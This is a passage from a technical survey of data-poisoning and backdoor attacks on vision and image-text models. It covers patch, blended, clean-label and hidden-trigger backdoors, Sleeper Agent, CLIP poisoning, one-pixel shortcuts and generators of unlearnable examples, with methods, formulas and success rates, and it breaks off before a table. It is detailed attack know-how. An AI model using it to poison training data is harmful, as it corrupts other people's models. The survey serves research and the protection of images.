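The street-sign experiment used 8,612 photographs and a detector that distinguishes stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The patch was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and scaled to the sign in the photograph. The model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits, 94.2% of those with the bomb, and 93.7% of those with the flower. Average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three points of the clean model's 90.0%. But the model trained with the bomb recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for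 the clean model, so a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop.

The backdoor also partly survived retraining. When a user retrained the last layers of a backdoored model on clean Swedish signs, accuracy was 74.9% without the patch and 61.6% with it.

In these experiments the attacker also ran the training, and Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings for some of the digit attacks, which someone who only supplies data cannot do. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary training procedure and found that 75 stamped and relabeled images among 50,000 were enough for the attack to work.

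### Spreading the pattern over the whole image

The blended attacks of Chen and colleagues also use false labels, but the pattern covers the whole photograph, so it can be much fainter. In one experiment, they blended a Hello Kitty cartoon into 115 faces at an opacity of 0.02, which is within the usual limit for additive noise. At test time, the cartoon made the model name the wrong person 83% of the time at an opacity of 0.2, but only 37% of the time at 0.1.

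A pattern of random pixels had to be more opaque in training than the cartoon, but people are less likely to notice it. At an opacity of 0.2, the cartoon looks like a watermark, while the random pattern is still hard to see. After training on 115 images with the random pattern at that opacity, the attack succeeded 54% of the time when the pattern was applied at the same opacity and 97% when it was applied at 0.5.

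Pretraining affected the two patterns in opposite ways. Chen and colleagues took a face-recognition network with 37 pretrained layers and trained only its last layer on the poisoned data. The cartoon then needed 1,154 poisoned images to succeed 93% of the time, while the random pattern needed only 11 to succeed nearly 100% of the time. A clean pretrained network therefore doesn't reliably protect against a trigger. The pretrained features may have happened to separate the random pattern from faces very clearly.

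### Correct labels

False labels make patch poisons easy to find. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of their work, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images. They used it to check a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of which had been stamped and relabeled. Among the 300 images whose labels had the lowest probability under the classifier, more than 20 were poisons with plainly wrong labels.

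A patch attack hardly works if the attacker stamps only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. Even when Turner and colleagues stamped a quarter of all images in the target class, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A stamped bird labeled "bird" still looks like a bird, so the network can classify it without relying on the patch.

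With the usual loss for classifiers, one training step pushes up the score for the correct label in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label. An image that the network already classifies with p = 0.99 therefore has a ninetieth of the influence of one with p = 0.1. The patched images have almost no influence, so the network learns little from them, and it splits that little between the patch and the bird.

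Turner and colleagues therefore made the content of the poisoned images harder to use before adding the patch. They did this in two ways:

- They added error-maximising noise, computed on a separate network, with an L2 size of up to about 1.2 on the scale from 0 to 1.
- They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns short codes into realistic images. They found a code that reproduces the training image, moved it a fifth of the way towards the code of an image from another class, and generated the picture in between.

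The labels still looked correct to people. With the noise, poisoning 75 images (1.5% of the target class) gave the attack a success rate above 50% for half of the classes. Turner and colleagues also measured the loss on the poisoned images with the patch removed. This loss stayed high throughout training, which shows the network was relying on the patch.

Error-maximising noise worked better than the GAN, although both make images hard to classify. Turner and colleagues suggest that because the GAN images are blurry, the network may learn to rely on the patch only when other features are weak. At test time, the patch appears on a sharp picture, such as one of a truck, and has to outweigh the truck's features. Error-maximising noise adds features of a wrong class to the training image, so the network learns to rely on the patch even when other features conflict with it. In a further test,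 adding a little random noise to the poisoned images helped the attack but adding a lot weakened it, which fits this explanation.

### A patch that is absent from the training data

Anyone who inspects the training data can still see the patch on a stamped image, even if the label is correct. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) left the patch out of the training data. Their poisoned images contain only small additive noise, and the attacker first shows the patch at test time.

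The method extends the feature collision of the dog-and-fish attack. Take an image s from the source class, which the attacker wants the model to misread, and paste the patch on it to get s̃. Take an image t from the target class. The poison z looks like t but has nearly the same internal features φ as the patched source image:

z = argmin over z of ‖φ(z) − φ(s̃)‖², with ‖z − t‖∞ < 16/255

A single poison would work only for one source image with the patch in one position, so Saha and colleagues computed many poisons together. In each round, they drew new source images, pasted the patch at random positions, matched each poison to a patched image with similar features, and changed the poison slightly to bring its features closer to that image's.

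The experiment retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, an older image network pretrained on ImageNet, to separate two classes. The training data had 800 clean images of the target class and 100 poisons. A 30×30 patch, which covers less than 2% of the image, then reduced accuracy on source images from 98.7% to 43.7%. Accuracy on clean images was still 98.2%. Visible patches with false labels did about as well, reducing accuracy to 42.4% with the same number of poisons.

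The attack was weaker on harder tasks. With 400 poisons and 20 classes instead of two, the network classified 69% of patched images from one chosen source class as the target class. When the patch had to work on images from every other class, this fell to 31%. Retraining more layers also weakened the attack, as it did the dog-and-fish attack. When Saha and colleagues retrained three layers instead of one, the network still classified 65% of the patched images correctly.

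Feature collision relies on fixed features, which a network trained from scratch doesn't have. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) solves this with gradient matching, the method that Geiping applied to single test images. It adds noise to images of the target class so that their training gradient matches the average gradient of many patched source images labelled as the target class.

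Two additions together raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 34% to 85%. First, the attacker perturbs the images with the largest training gradients, since these move the weights most. Second, the attacker retrains the surrogate on the poisoned data several times while computing the noise. Choosing the images alone raised the rate to 63%, and retraining alone raised it to 59%.

The 85% success rate is for a ResNet-18 with noise of 16/255 on 1% of the training set. All 500 poisoned images come from the target class, so they make up a tenth of it. With 50 poisoned images, the success rate was 25%. Halving the noise to 8/255 while keeping all 500 reduced it from 85% to 37%. On ImageNet, Souri and colleagues reached 44% by perturbing 0.05% of the images, roughly 640, or about half of a typical class.

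These results are for an attacker who knows the victim's architecture. Noise computed on a single ResNet-18 worked only about 30% of the time on other networks, while noise computed on several architectures worked 54% of the time on networks outside that set.

Souri and colleagues also tested the two older clean-label attacks on networks trained from scratch, with the same 1% of images and the same limit of 16/255. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 4.1% of the time and the attack of Turner and colleagues 3.7%, compared with 80.5% for Sleeper Agent. The result for Turner and colleagues is surprising because they had reported successful attacks on networks trained from scratch with only 300 images and a patch of strength 16/255. However, they limited the accompanying noise only in L2 norm, so it could change single pixels by more than 16/255. Souri and colleagues faded all the perturbations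 to fit within 16/255, which may have made the images too easy to classify again for the attack to work.

### Patches in image–text training

Many large vision models train on web pictures paired with captions instead of labels. CLIP, the best-known method of this kind, trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get similar features. This is a form of contrastive learning, which brings the features of matching items together and pushes those of other items apart. To classify a picture, a user compares its features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest phrase.

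*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) puts a 16×16 checkerboard on ordinary pictures and pairs them with many different captions that mention the target, such as "basketball". The captions vary because training could match a single caption to the patched pictures by changing only the text's features. When there are many captions, it is simpler to change the features of the picture.

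With 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million, or 0.01%, the patch succeeded about half the time. Chen and colleagues had already poisoned face recognition at a similar rate. The difference here is that nobody reads through millions of captions from the web, so false captions that a careful reader would notice can go undetected.

The poisoning rate was a poor measure of the danger, because 300 poisons had almost the same effect in a dataset of 50,000 pairs as in one of 3 million. Larger models were also easier to poison. A network with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, while one with 30 million learned it every time.

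### Where to put the patch when there are no labels

Contrastive learning can also work with images alone. The victim takes two random crops of each image and trains the network to give them similar features. Later, a user trains a small classifier on these features. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) reviews backdoors in contrastive learning for images, image–text pairs and graphs, and in federated learning, where many parties train a shared model.

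An early attack on contrastive learning pastes the trigger on pictures of the target class. If one crop of a picture shows the trigger and another shows the object, the network learns to treat them as similar. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) explains that the network has to learn both the trigger and the object from the poisoned pictures. The object dominates if the trigger is too weak, leaving little to connect the poisoned pictures to one another, while a trigger that is too strong weakens their link to the target class.

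Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, identified a further problem. At test time, the trigger appears on a panda, and the panda's own features can outweigh it. Let u be the features of a target-class picture, scaled to length 1, and v those of a panda with the trigger. Write a for the part of v along u, and v⊥ for the rest. The similarity of the two pictures is

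cos(v, u) = a / √(a² + ‖v⊥‖²)

Training can raise this by increasing a or by shrinking v⊥, which contains whatever is specific to the panda. Pasting triggers on pictures of dogs does little to shrink v⊥, because those pictures contain no pandas. Turner and colleagues had found a similar effect with labels: a patch worked better if it had to compete with other features during training.

A poisoned image in Noisy Alignment places a clean picture of the target class beside an unrelated picture that contains the trigger. The attack works when one random crop falls inside the clean picture and another falls inside the other picture and contains the whole trigger. The researchers proved, under a simplified model of random cropping, that this is most likely when the two pictures have the same height and touch, and the trigger is in the centre of its picture.

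The centre is the best place for the trigger because more crops contain all of it there. Suppose the picture is 224 pixels wide, the trigger is 50 pixels wide, and a crop is 150 pixels wide. The crop can start anywhere from pixel 0 to pixel 74. If the trigger is in the centre, from pixel 87 to 137, every crop contains all of it. If the trigger is at the left edge, only the crop that starts at pixel 0 does.

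The main experiment used ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and about 650 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the training set. Each trigger measured 50×50 pixels. The table gives attack success rates in percent for four contrastive learning methods. CorruptEncoder is an earlier attack that also chooses the layout to suit random crops. BLTO, from *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024), uses a faint trigger computed by a neural network.

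| Victim's method | Noisy Alignment | Trigger on target class | CorruptEncoder | BLTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 84.8 | 50.9 | 55.1 | 45.1 |
| BYOL | 71.4 | 70.2 | 20.4 | 77.6 |
| SimSiam | 97.1 | 51.2 | 26.1 | 31.6 |
| SimCLR | 64.8 | 33.9 | 42.1 | 51.0 |

BLTO did better on BYOL, but its trigger resembles the target class so closely that even a clean network often assigns triggered images to that class. Corrected for this, BLTO's score on BYOL was 47.1%. Noisy Alignment's advantage also depends on the victim's training method, since on BYOL it beat the simple paste by only about one point.

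A test with image–text training supports the idea that the trigger should compete with other content. Chen, Gui and colleagues put the trigger on 250 pictures in a set of 50,000 image–text pairs and gave those pictures captions describing the target class. The attack succeeded 87.1% of the time when the pictures showed the target class and every time when they showed something else.

The attack's success on images alone comes from the crops. When the victim used only crops that covered at least 80% of the image, the success rate fell from 82.3% to 0.5%. But contrastive learning also needs small crops, so accuracy on clean images fell from 66.1% to 42.9%.

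### One pixel per class

A local change can also lower overall accuracy. Turner and colleagues found this by accident when they put their patch on every image of a class. The network relied entirely on the patch and misclassified all clean test images of that class. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) did this for every class at once with a single pixel.

All images of a class get the same colour at the same position. To choose them for CIFAR-10, the method tries all 1,024 positions with eight colours, in which red, green and blue are each either 0 or 1. That makes 8,192 candidates per class. For each candidate, let d be the difference between the new colour and an image's original colour at that position, added up over the three channels. The method picks the candidate with the highest

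mean(d) / variance(d)

over the images of the class. If the top corner is bright in nearly all pictures of ships, for example, a black pixel there scores well because it stands out in every picture by about the same amount. The search needs no surrogate model.

A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 15.6% accuracy on the clean test set, compared with 94.0% when trained on clean images and 19.6% when trained on images with error-minimising noise. Five other architectures, including two small vision transformers, scored between 11.5% and 22.2%. Wu and colleagues then moved the perturbations onto other training images. The network predicted the perturbation's label 72% of the time, compared with 49% for a network trained on error-minimising noise.

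This result is less odd when the perturbations are measured in L2. Changing one pixel from black to white has an L2 size of √3, or about 1.73, which is almost exactly the maximum for noise of 8/255 spread over the whole image.

Concentrating the change in one pixel helps it survive adversarial training, in which the victim adds the most harmful small noise to each image at every training step. Adversarial training largely undoes error-minimising noise, and a ResNet-18 trained this way on data with that noise reached 83.0%. But the victim's noise can change each pixel only slightly, so it cannot hide a pixel that has moved across much of the brightness scale. Wu and colleagues report that adversarial training does not remove their shortcut. They also combined the pixel with error-minimising noise in a dataset called CIFAR-10-S. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained on that dataset scored 10.6%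 on clean images, about the same as guessing.

The one-pixel attack in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) searches for a pixel to change in a given test image so that a clean model misclassifies it. Despite the similar name, the attack does not involve the training data.

### Size and position

Larger patches generally work better, up to a point. In the hidden-trigger experiments, the network still classified 63% of source images correctly with a 15×15 patch, 44% with a 30×30 patch and 12% with a 60×60 patch. The 60×60 patch covers 7% of the image and may simply hide part of the object. Carlini and Terzis found that on 224×224-pixel images, 2×2 patches failed, 4×4 patches began to work, and patches larger than 16×16 brought no clear gain.

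Patches over the same area of the face can also differ in how well they work. Chen and colleagues repeated their faint-sunglasses attack with thin black frames. With 57 poisoned faces, which had been enough for the sunglasses, the attack succeeded only 7% of the time with large frames. The frames needed about ten times as many images, probably because they change much less of the face.

A model learns a patch more easily when it stays in one place, but *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) showed that a fixed trigger can fail if its position or appearance at test time differs from training. The victim's training can also cause this mismatch. When Turner and colleagues trained with random flips and small crops, a patch in one corner became almost useless. Placing copies in all four corners solved the problem, and the attack then worked better than without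 flips and crops.

Carlini and Terzis tested how the best placement of a patch depends on the number of poisoned images. With 75 poisoned images, a patch always in the upper left corner had a clear effect, while randomly placed patches had almost none. Above about 300, random placement was much stronger, and the patch then worked anywhere in a test image. For Sleeper Agent, where the patch never appears in the training images, computing the noise for random patch positions instead of a fixed corner raised the success rate from 19% to 34%.

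### Opacity and physical use

Like the sunglasses, a small patch can be faint in the training images and stronger at test. When Turner and colleagues limited their patch to a change of 16/255 per pixel value, it failed with 75 poisoned images but worked with 300. Whenever the faint patch succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength patch almost always succeeded.

Whether a visible patch is acceptable at test time depends on who might see it. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that people and machines can easily spot a visible trigger, while a hidden one is harder to use in the physical world because the attacker would have to interfere with the signal on its way to the model. Saha and colleagues consider ease of use more important than invisibility at test time. Defenders can also try to reconstruct a fixed patch from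 the trained model, so some attackers vary the trigger from image to image.

The physical tests were small. Gu and colleagues put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and their model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. Chen and colleagues photographed five people from five angles wearing real sunglasses and reading glasses. Poisoning the training data with digitally edited images alone was not enough for the attack to work on these photographs, so for each person tested, they added 20 real photographs of the other four. With the sunglasses and 40 poisoned images in total, the attack worked in every photograph of two of the people. For the other three, it still failed in some photographs with 200 poisoned images. The reading glasses were less reliable than the sunglasses.

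## How does a generative model learn to produce poisoning noise?

Reusing a patch takes little computation, because the attacker stamps the same pattern on every image. Noise that differs from image to image normally requires a separate search for each one. Fowl and colleagues, for example, took 250 gradient steps per image. Each step runs the image forwards through the surrogate and then backwards. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass, so 250 steps take about as much as 750 forward passes. A perturbation generator has to be trained first, but it then replaces each search with a single forward pass.

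Whether a generator saves time depends on how many images it perturbs. If training takes time T and a forward pass takes time c, perturbing n images takes T + nc, or T/n + c per image. Van Vlijmen and colleagues measured T on CIFAR-10 for their own generator, ShortcutGen, and for DeepConfuse, by Feng and colleagues, using the same graphics card. ShortcutGen took two hours to train and DeepConfuse took ten days. Spread over the 50,000 training images, that is 0.14 seconds per image for ShortcutGen and 17 seconds for DeepConfuse. DeepConfuse would have to perturb six million images before its training time per image fell to 0.14 seconds. CIFAR-10 is far smaller than that, so a generator that takes so long to train is only worth training if it also works on images outside its training set.

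Most of these generators are meant for people who, like the defender with the selfie, want to protect their own pictures. Researchers call the protected pictures unlearnable examples.

### What the generator receives

A generator's inputs limit how its noise can vary. If the only input is the image, the poisoner can use the generator without knowing any labels, but the generator has to recognise cats to give them all a similar pattern. If the only input is a label, the output is the same for every image with that label, which is ordinary class-wise noise. With both inputs, the pattern can vary within a class and still identify the class.

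A text works like a label that isn't limited to a fixed set of classes. It can name a class, as "a photo of a cat" does, or be a full caption that may fit only one picture. Some generators also take a random code, a list of random numbers chosen independently of the image, which lets them produce many different perturbations for the same text.

### DeepConfuse

Feng and colleagues replace the noise δ in the two-level problem described earlier with the output g(x; ξ) of a generator, and search for the generator's weights ξ. For CIFAR-10, the generator is a U-Net, an encoder–decoder that also passes fine detail directly from the encoder to the decoder. The surrogate f is a small convolutional network.

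The poisoner wants a high loss on clean images. These contain no noise, so the generator affects this loss only through the training of f. If the poisoner holds the surrogate's weights fixed, the gradient for the generator is zero. Feng and colleagues therefore use a pseudo-update, which computes the weights θ' that the surrogate would have after one more training step on the perturbed images:

θ' = θ − α∇θ L(f(x + g(x; ξ); θ), y)

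ξ ← ξ + β∇ξ L(f(x; θ'), y)

The second line changes the generator so that this training step makes the surrogate perform worse on clean images. As in gradient matching, the effect depends on how two gradients align. Here the generator learns to make the surrogate's gradient on the perturbed images point away from its gradient on the clean ones.

Feng and colleagues found that neither network converged when they simply alternated between updating the surrogate and updating the generator. A plausible reason is that a surrogate trained this way has learned from the noise of many earlier generators, while a real victim trains on one fixed set of perturbed images. Their procedure, which borrows an idea from reinforcement learning, therefore keeps the generator still while the surrogate trains:

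1. Start a new surrogate with random weights and train it on noise from the current generator. Record the weights and the images used at every step.
2. Go back through the recorded steps in order. At each one, compute the pseudo-update and adjust the generator.
3. Repeat this 500 times, with a new surrogate each time.

Recording every step takes a lot of memory. The CIFAR-10 surrogate has roughly 390,000 weights, and one pass through the data in batches of 64 takes 782 steps, so recording it would mean storing about 300 million numbers. A second version of the algorithm avoids this by using two copies of the generator. One supplies the noise the surrogate trains on, while the other receives the pseudo-updates and replaces the first at the end of the round.

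The table shows test accuracy in percent on three datasets. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits, and the ImageNet task was to tell bulbuls, a kind of bird, from jellyfish. The last column shows accuracy when the trained classifier received only the noise that the generator computed for the test images.

| Dataset | Budget (L-infinity) | Clean training | Perturbed training | Noise alone |
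|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.32 | 0.25 | 95.15 |
| Two ImageNet classes | 0.1 | 88.5 | 54.2 | 93.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 77.28 | 28.77 | 72.98 |

The noise budget is about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and more than nine times as large for MNIST, where accuracy dropped suddenly only once the budget exceeded 0.15. The ImageNet model learned almost nothing useful, since its accuracy was close to the 50% that guessing gives with two classes. Its accuracy also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 11 points over ten runs.

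In the noise-alone test, the classifier could identify the class of most test images from the generator's noise, although the generator had not trained on those images and never receives a label. The generator must have recognised the class from the picture and marked it in the noise. On CIFAR-10, the noise was enough to predict the label 73% of the time, compared with 77% for a network trained on clean images. If an image-only generator depends on recognition in this way, it should do badly on pictures whose classes it cannot tell apart.

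The noise also worked against random forests and support vector machines, two older kinds of classifier, which did poorly after training on the perturbed digits. Feng and colleagues could also control which errors the victim model made, by giving the generator a false label for each class and lowering the loss on that label. When the false label was the next digit up, the victim model gave it to 79.7% of clean test digits. Fowl and colleagues pursued the same goal two years later with class-targeted noise that they computed image by image.

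### A classifier with random weights

ShortcutGen is faster because its surrogate F never changes. Only the generator G trains, with an error-minimising loss:

min over G of Σ L(F(x + G(x)), y)

Van Vlijmen and colleagues first used a well-trained network as F, and the resulting noise lowered the victim's accuracy by only 2%. This agrees with the earlier texture example, in which noise that lowered the loss only made a true feature clearer.

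The remedy was to give F random weights and keep them fixed. Such a network's outputs have no useful connection with whether an image shows a cat or a dog. To get the output "cat", the generator has to add whatever pattern produces it, and because F is fixed, the same kind of pattern works for every cat. A network with random weights also resembles a victim model at the start of training, so the noise should contain patterns that victims learn early.

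The next table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images after 60 passes through the training data, and the highest accuracy it reached during training. The highest accuracy matters because a victim can stop training early.

| Noise | Final accuracy (%) | Peak accuracy (%) | Pass with the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 94.2 | 58 |
| Class-targeted error-maximising | 9.1 | 50.5 | 2 |
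| DeepConfuse | 13.3 | 32.6 | 1 |
| ShortcutGen | 10.5 | 61.0 | 4 |
| ShortcutGen with augmentation | 36.0 | 39.2 | 36 |
| Both ShortcutGen versions combined | 6.4 | 41.0 | 2 |

The version with augmentation randomly alters the perturbed images before they reach F. This lowered the peak accuracy by more than 20 points but weakened the effect at the end of training. Combining the two perturbations by taking the larger value at each pixel gave the lowest final accuracy. But the iterative error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues had the lowest peak, at 24.3%, so it did the most harm to a victim who stops training when accuracy peaks.

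DeepConfuse also did better than ShortcutGen by this measure. On each of four other architectures, DeepConfuse led to a lower peak accuracy than the combined ShortcutGen noise, but a higher final accuracy. The ten days of training apparently made DeepConfuse's noise somewhat more resistant to early stopping, perhaps because DeepConfuse learns from whole simulated training runs, including their first steps.

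### Labels as an input

Photographs often have more than one label. CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, labels each picture with 40 yes-or-no attributes, which allows more than a trillion (2⁴⁰) combinations. A poisoner cannot give each combination its own pattern, since there are only 162,770 training images. *MTL-UE* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduced a generator for images with multiple labels.

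The generator learns 80 vectors, one for "yes" and one for "no" on each of 40 attributes. For each image, it joins the 40 vectors that match the labels to an encoded version of the image and decodes the result into noise of at most 8/255. The training loss can come from any method that uses a surrogate, such as error-minimising noise. One extra loss term pushes the "yes" and "no" vectors for the same attribute apart. Another keeps the vectors of different attributes close to perpendicular, so that their effects on the noise interfere less.

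Yu and colleagues then removed parts of the generator to see which inputs mattered. They measured the average accuracy of a network that predicts all 40 attributes at once. After training on clean images, the network scored 91.1%.

| How the noise was computed | Error-minimising | Class-targeted error-maximising |
|---|---|---|
| Image by image, without a generator | 75.7 | 85.2 |
| Generator with the image only | 90.8 | 88.1 |
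| Generator with the labels only | 74.5 | 62.4 |
| Generator with both | 74.4 | 59.5 |

A generator given only the image did worse than no generator, while one given only the label kept most of its effectiveness. Most of the benefit therefore came from the labels, which keep the noise consistent within a class. When a poisoner optimises noise separately for each image, it can become inconsistent even across images that share a label.

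The difference was larger when victims trained a separate network for each attribute. These networks averaged 89.9% with error-minimising noise made image by image, almost the same as after clean training, but 74.3% with noise from the full generator.

Label vectors also let the owner keep some attributes learnable. For each of these, the owner gives the generator the average of the attribute's vectors instead of the one that matches the label. Yu and colleagues tried this on UTKFace, a set of faces labeled by age, race and gender, protecting only age and race. A separately trained gender classifier scored 91.0%, compared with 91.9% on clean data, while an age classifier fell from 60.5% to 10.3%. When one network learned all three tasks, gender classification also suffered because the shared layers learned the noise.

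*Ungeneralizable Examples* (2024) makes an exception for a particular network instead of a task. Its generator trains on three losses. A gradient-matching loss keeps the images useful to an authorised network, a feature-distance loss makes them useless to other networks, and a third loss is meant to stop anyone from recovering the original images through the authorised network.

### Texts as an input

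Most of these methods protect a photograph by running it through the generator or optimising noise for it. People without suitable hardware would have to upload the unprotected picture to a service, which defeats part of the purpose. *T2UE* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a generator that receives only a text description and a random code. The user sends a description to the service, gets noise back, and adds the noise to the picture at home.

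The design comes from a network that turns texts into pictures. CLIP's text encoder converts the description into a vector e. The generator starts from the random code and enlarges it step by step into noise. In each block, it rescales the internal values h using the text:

γ(e) ⊙ (h − μ)/σ + β(e)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of h, and γ and β are small networks that turn the text vector into a scale and a shift. This lets the text affect the noise at several levels of detail.

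The surrogate is a pretrained CLIP model with fixed weights. During training, the generator adds noise to ordinary captioned pictures and learns to lower CLIP's contrastive loss on them. A victim's model trained on such pairs can match the noise to the caption and learn little about the pictures.

Ma and colleagues tested this by training a new CLIP model with a ResNet-50 on protected data, then using it to find captions for clean pictures. The figures are the percentages of pictures for which a correct caption was in the first ten results.

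| Training data | Flickr30k | Tiny-MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 49.3 | 33.3 |
| T2UE | 18.2 | 7.4 |
| Error-minimising noise computed from the images | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Random guessing | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Access to the images still makes the noise stronger, so users who keep their images private get weaker protection. CIFAR-10 was an exception, where a ResNet-18 reached 13.8% accuracy with sample-wise T2UE noise and 15.4% with error-minimising noise. But the texts there were of the form "a photo of a cat", so the generator received the exact label in words.

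Surprisingly, a trained, fixed surrogate works here even though it failed in ShortcutGen. The difference may arise because T2UE computes the noise from the text without using the image, so all images with the same text get related patterns. A victim model can learn such a pattern as a sign of the label even if the pattern resembles a real feature.

### New pictures

The easiest way to test a generator is on new images from the same source. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (2024) trained a U-Net on part of a dataset, used it to perturb the whole dataset, and found that the U-Net worked well on images it had not been trained on. Such a generator would help an owner whose collection keeps growing, since a small share of clean images can be enough to spoil other attacks. Feng and colleagues' noise-alone test also supports this kind of generalisation.

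Generators are much less effective on datasets they weren't trained on. Van Vlijmen and colleagues took generators trained on CIFAR-10 and applied them to MNIST and to a subset of ImageNet. With clean training data, the victim model scored 100% on the digits and 89.6% on the photographs. With DeepConfuse noise, the model still scored 97.4% and 84.4%. The combined ShortcutGen noise lowered accuracy on the digits to 86.6%, but it did no better than DeepConfuse on the photographs, where the model scored 85.4%.

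These results fit the idea that an image-only generator has to recognise the classes. Van Vlijmen and colleagues plotted the internal features of their generator and found that the CIFAR-10 classes formed fully separate groups. The groups were less distinct for MNIST and least distinct for ImageNet, where the noise had little effect. They suggest that a generator with more general features could do better.

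*UnSeg* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes such features from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network pretrained on 11 million images to outline objects. It uses them to generate noise meant to protect pictures from segmentation models, which assign every pixel to an object or a class. UnSeg freezes SAM and adds three trainable vectors, which combine with SAM's image features to produce noise in the three colour channels. The generator also receives a mask that marks the object to protect, and the noise can reach 8/255 inside the mask but only 2/255 outside it.

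Training follows the error-minimising method, alternating between the generator and a surrogate that learns to outline objects. At first the noise lowered the surrogate's loss so quickly that the surrogate had little left to learn. Sun and colleagues solved this by dividing the noise budget by a fixed number during training and restoring the full budget afterwards. The budget is easy to change because it only multiplies the output of the tanh function. On one dataset, the change strengthened the poisoning, lowering the mean overlap between predicted and true regions from 19% to 7.2%, compared with 70.6% for a model trained on clean images.

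Training the generator took about ten hours on eight graphics cards and used 44,320 images. The generator then worked on several other image collections without retraining. On COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, the average precision of a model that outlines individual objects fell from 43.7 to 4.0. The same perturbed images reduced the average precision of an object detector from 48.7 to 6.1.

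This success had two limits. The masks came from human annotations, so the generator received much of the information the victim model was meant to learn. The protection was also uneven when Sun and colleagues covered only five classes of a dataset. The overlap score for birds fell from 84.4% to 58.6%.

Other generators use text to help them transfer to new datasets. *One for All* (2024) uses pretrained image–text models to connect images with written concepts, and trains the generator to separate those concepts. In *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) observe that most existing noise loses much of its effect on unseen data or tasks. They train their generator on artificial images that differ from the original data, and use a contrastive loss to tie the noise to the class labels so that it depends less on the image. Yu and colleagues likewise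 found that labels matter more than the image. In *MUGEN*, Liu, Zhao and Liu (2026) note that both methods need descriptions of the concepts or classes during optimisation, and that transfer has mostly been tested within vision.

### New labels

The person who protects a picture may label it "cat", while the person who trains on it labels it "animal" or "Siamese". *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) tests this mismatch by giving each method the labels that an ImageNet network predicted for the images, then training victim models with the datasets' own labels.

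Older types of noise were weak under these conditions, whether or not a generator produced them. On a set of 37 cat and dog breeds, a ResNet-18 scored 62.3% after training on clean data, 53.7% after training on data with DeepConfuse noise, and 53.0% with error-minimising noise.

The method proposed in the same work does without labels. It extracts features with a pretrained network, sorts the images into ten clusters by similarity, and computes one perturbation for each cluster. The perturbation for cluster i should move all its images to the centre of the next cluster:

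min over θᵢ of Σ d(f(x + G(z; θᵢ)), μᵢ₊₁)

The sum runs over the images x in cluster i, f extracts the features, d is a distance, μᵢ₊₁ is the centre of the next cluster, and z is random noise. The generator G receives neither the image nor a label, and it starts with new weights for every cluster. It therefore only serves to find ten fixed patterns, and the poisoner could discard it afterwards.

Accuracy on the breeds fell to 12.2% when the feature extractor was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and to 4.7% when it was CLIP. The noise also kept accuracy close to chance when the researchers merged the 37 breeds into as few as five classes. These tests used a noise budget of 16/255, twice the usual size. In a test on photographs of cars, the strongest version lowered the accuracy of models trained on Microsoft Azure from 48.5% to 22.5%, and that of models trained on Baidu PaddlePaddle from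 83.7% to 11.5%.

Ten patterns are too few to distinguish 37 breeds, so the network must have used the pictures as well. When the researchers added the noise to test images, accuracy exceeded 60%, close to that of a network trained and tested on clean images. The network could tell breeds apart, but only when the noise was present.

### New tasks

UnSeg's success on object detection suggested that its noise might protect images in general. *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples* (Qu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Taskonomy, a dataset annotated for many tasks. UnSeg had almost no effect on a network trained to recognise scene types, which reached 68.9% accuracy, compared with 71.0% after clean training and 69.4% with random noise.

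UnSeg's masks may explain part of this failure. The noise is stronger inside the mask, so its edge follows the outline of the object. A network that learns outlines or locations can use that edge as a shortcut, but the edge is much less useful for recognizing whether a room is a kitchen.

Qu and colleagues kept the architecture of UnSeg but changed the training to reward noise that carries over from one task to another. Their method, MCT-UEG, repeatedly picks two tasks, A and B. It simulates a training step for the generator on task A,

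w' = w − α∇L_A(w)

where w stands for the generator's weights, and then measures the loss L_B(w') on task B. As with the pseudo-update in DeepConfuse, the method differentiates through the simulated step, but here the step belongs to the generator. This favours weights at which the gradients for the two tasks point the same way, so that improving the noise for one task also improves it for the other. Another term measures how much the loss on task A rises when the weights move a small step in the direction of steepest increase. Keeping this rise small should make the generator less sensitive to differences between its training data and new data.

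The table compares the two generators on Taskonomy. In one experiment, both trained on six versions of interactive segmentation, in which a user points out the object to outline. In the other, they trained on a mixture of semantic segmentation, object detection and human pose estimation. A higher error in the last column means stronger protection.

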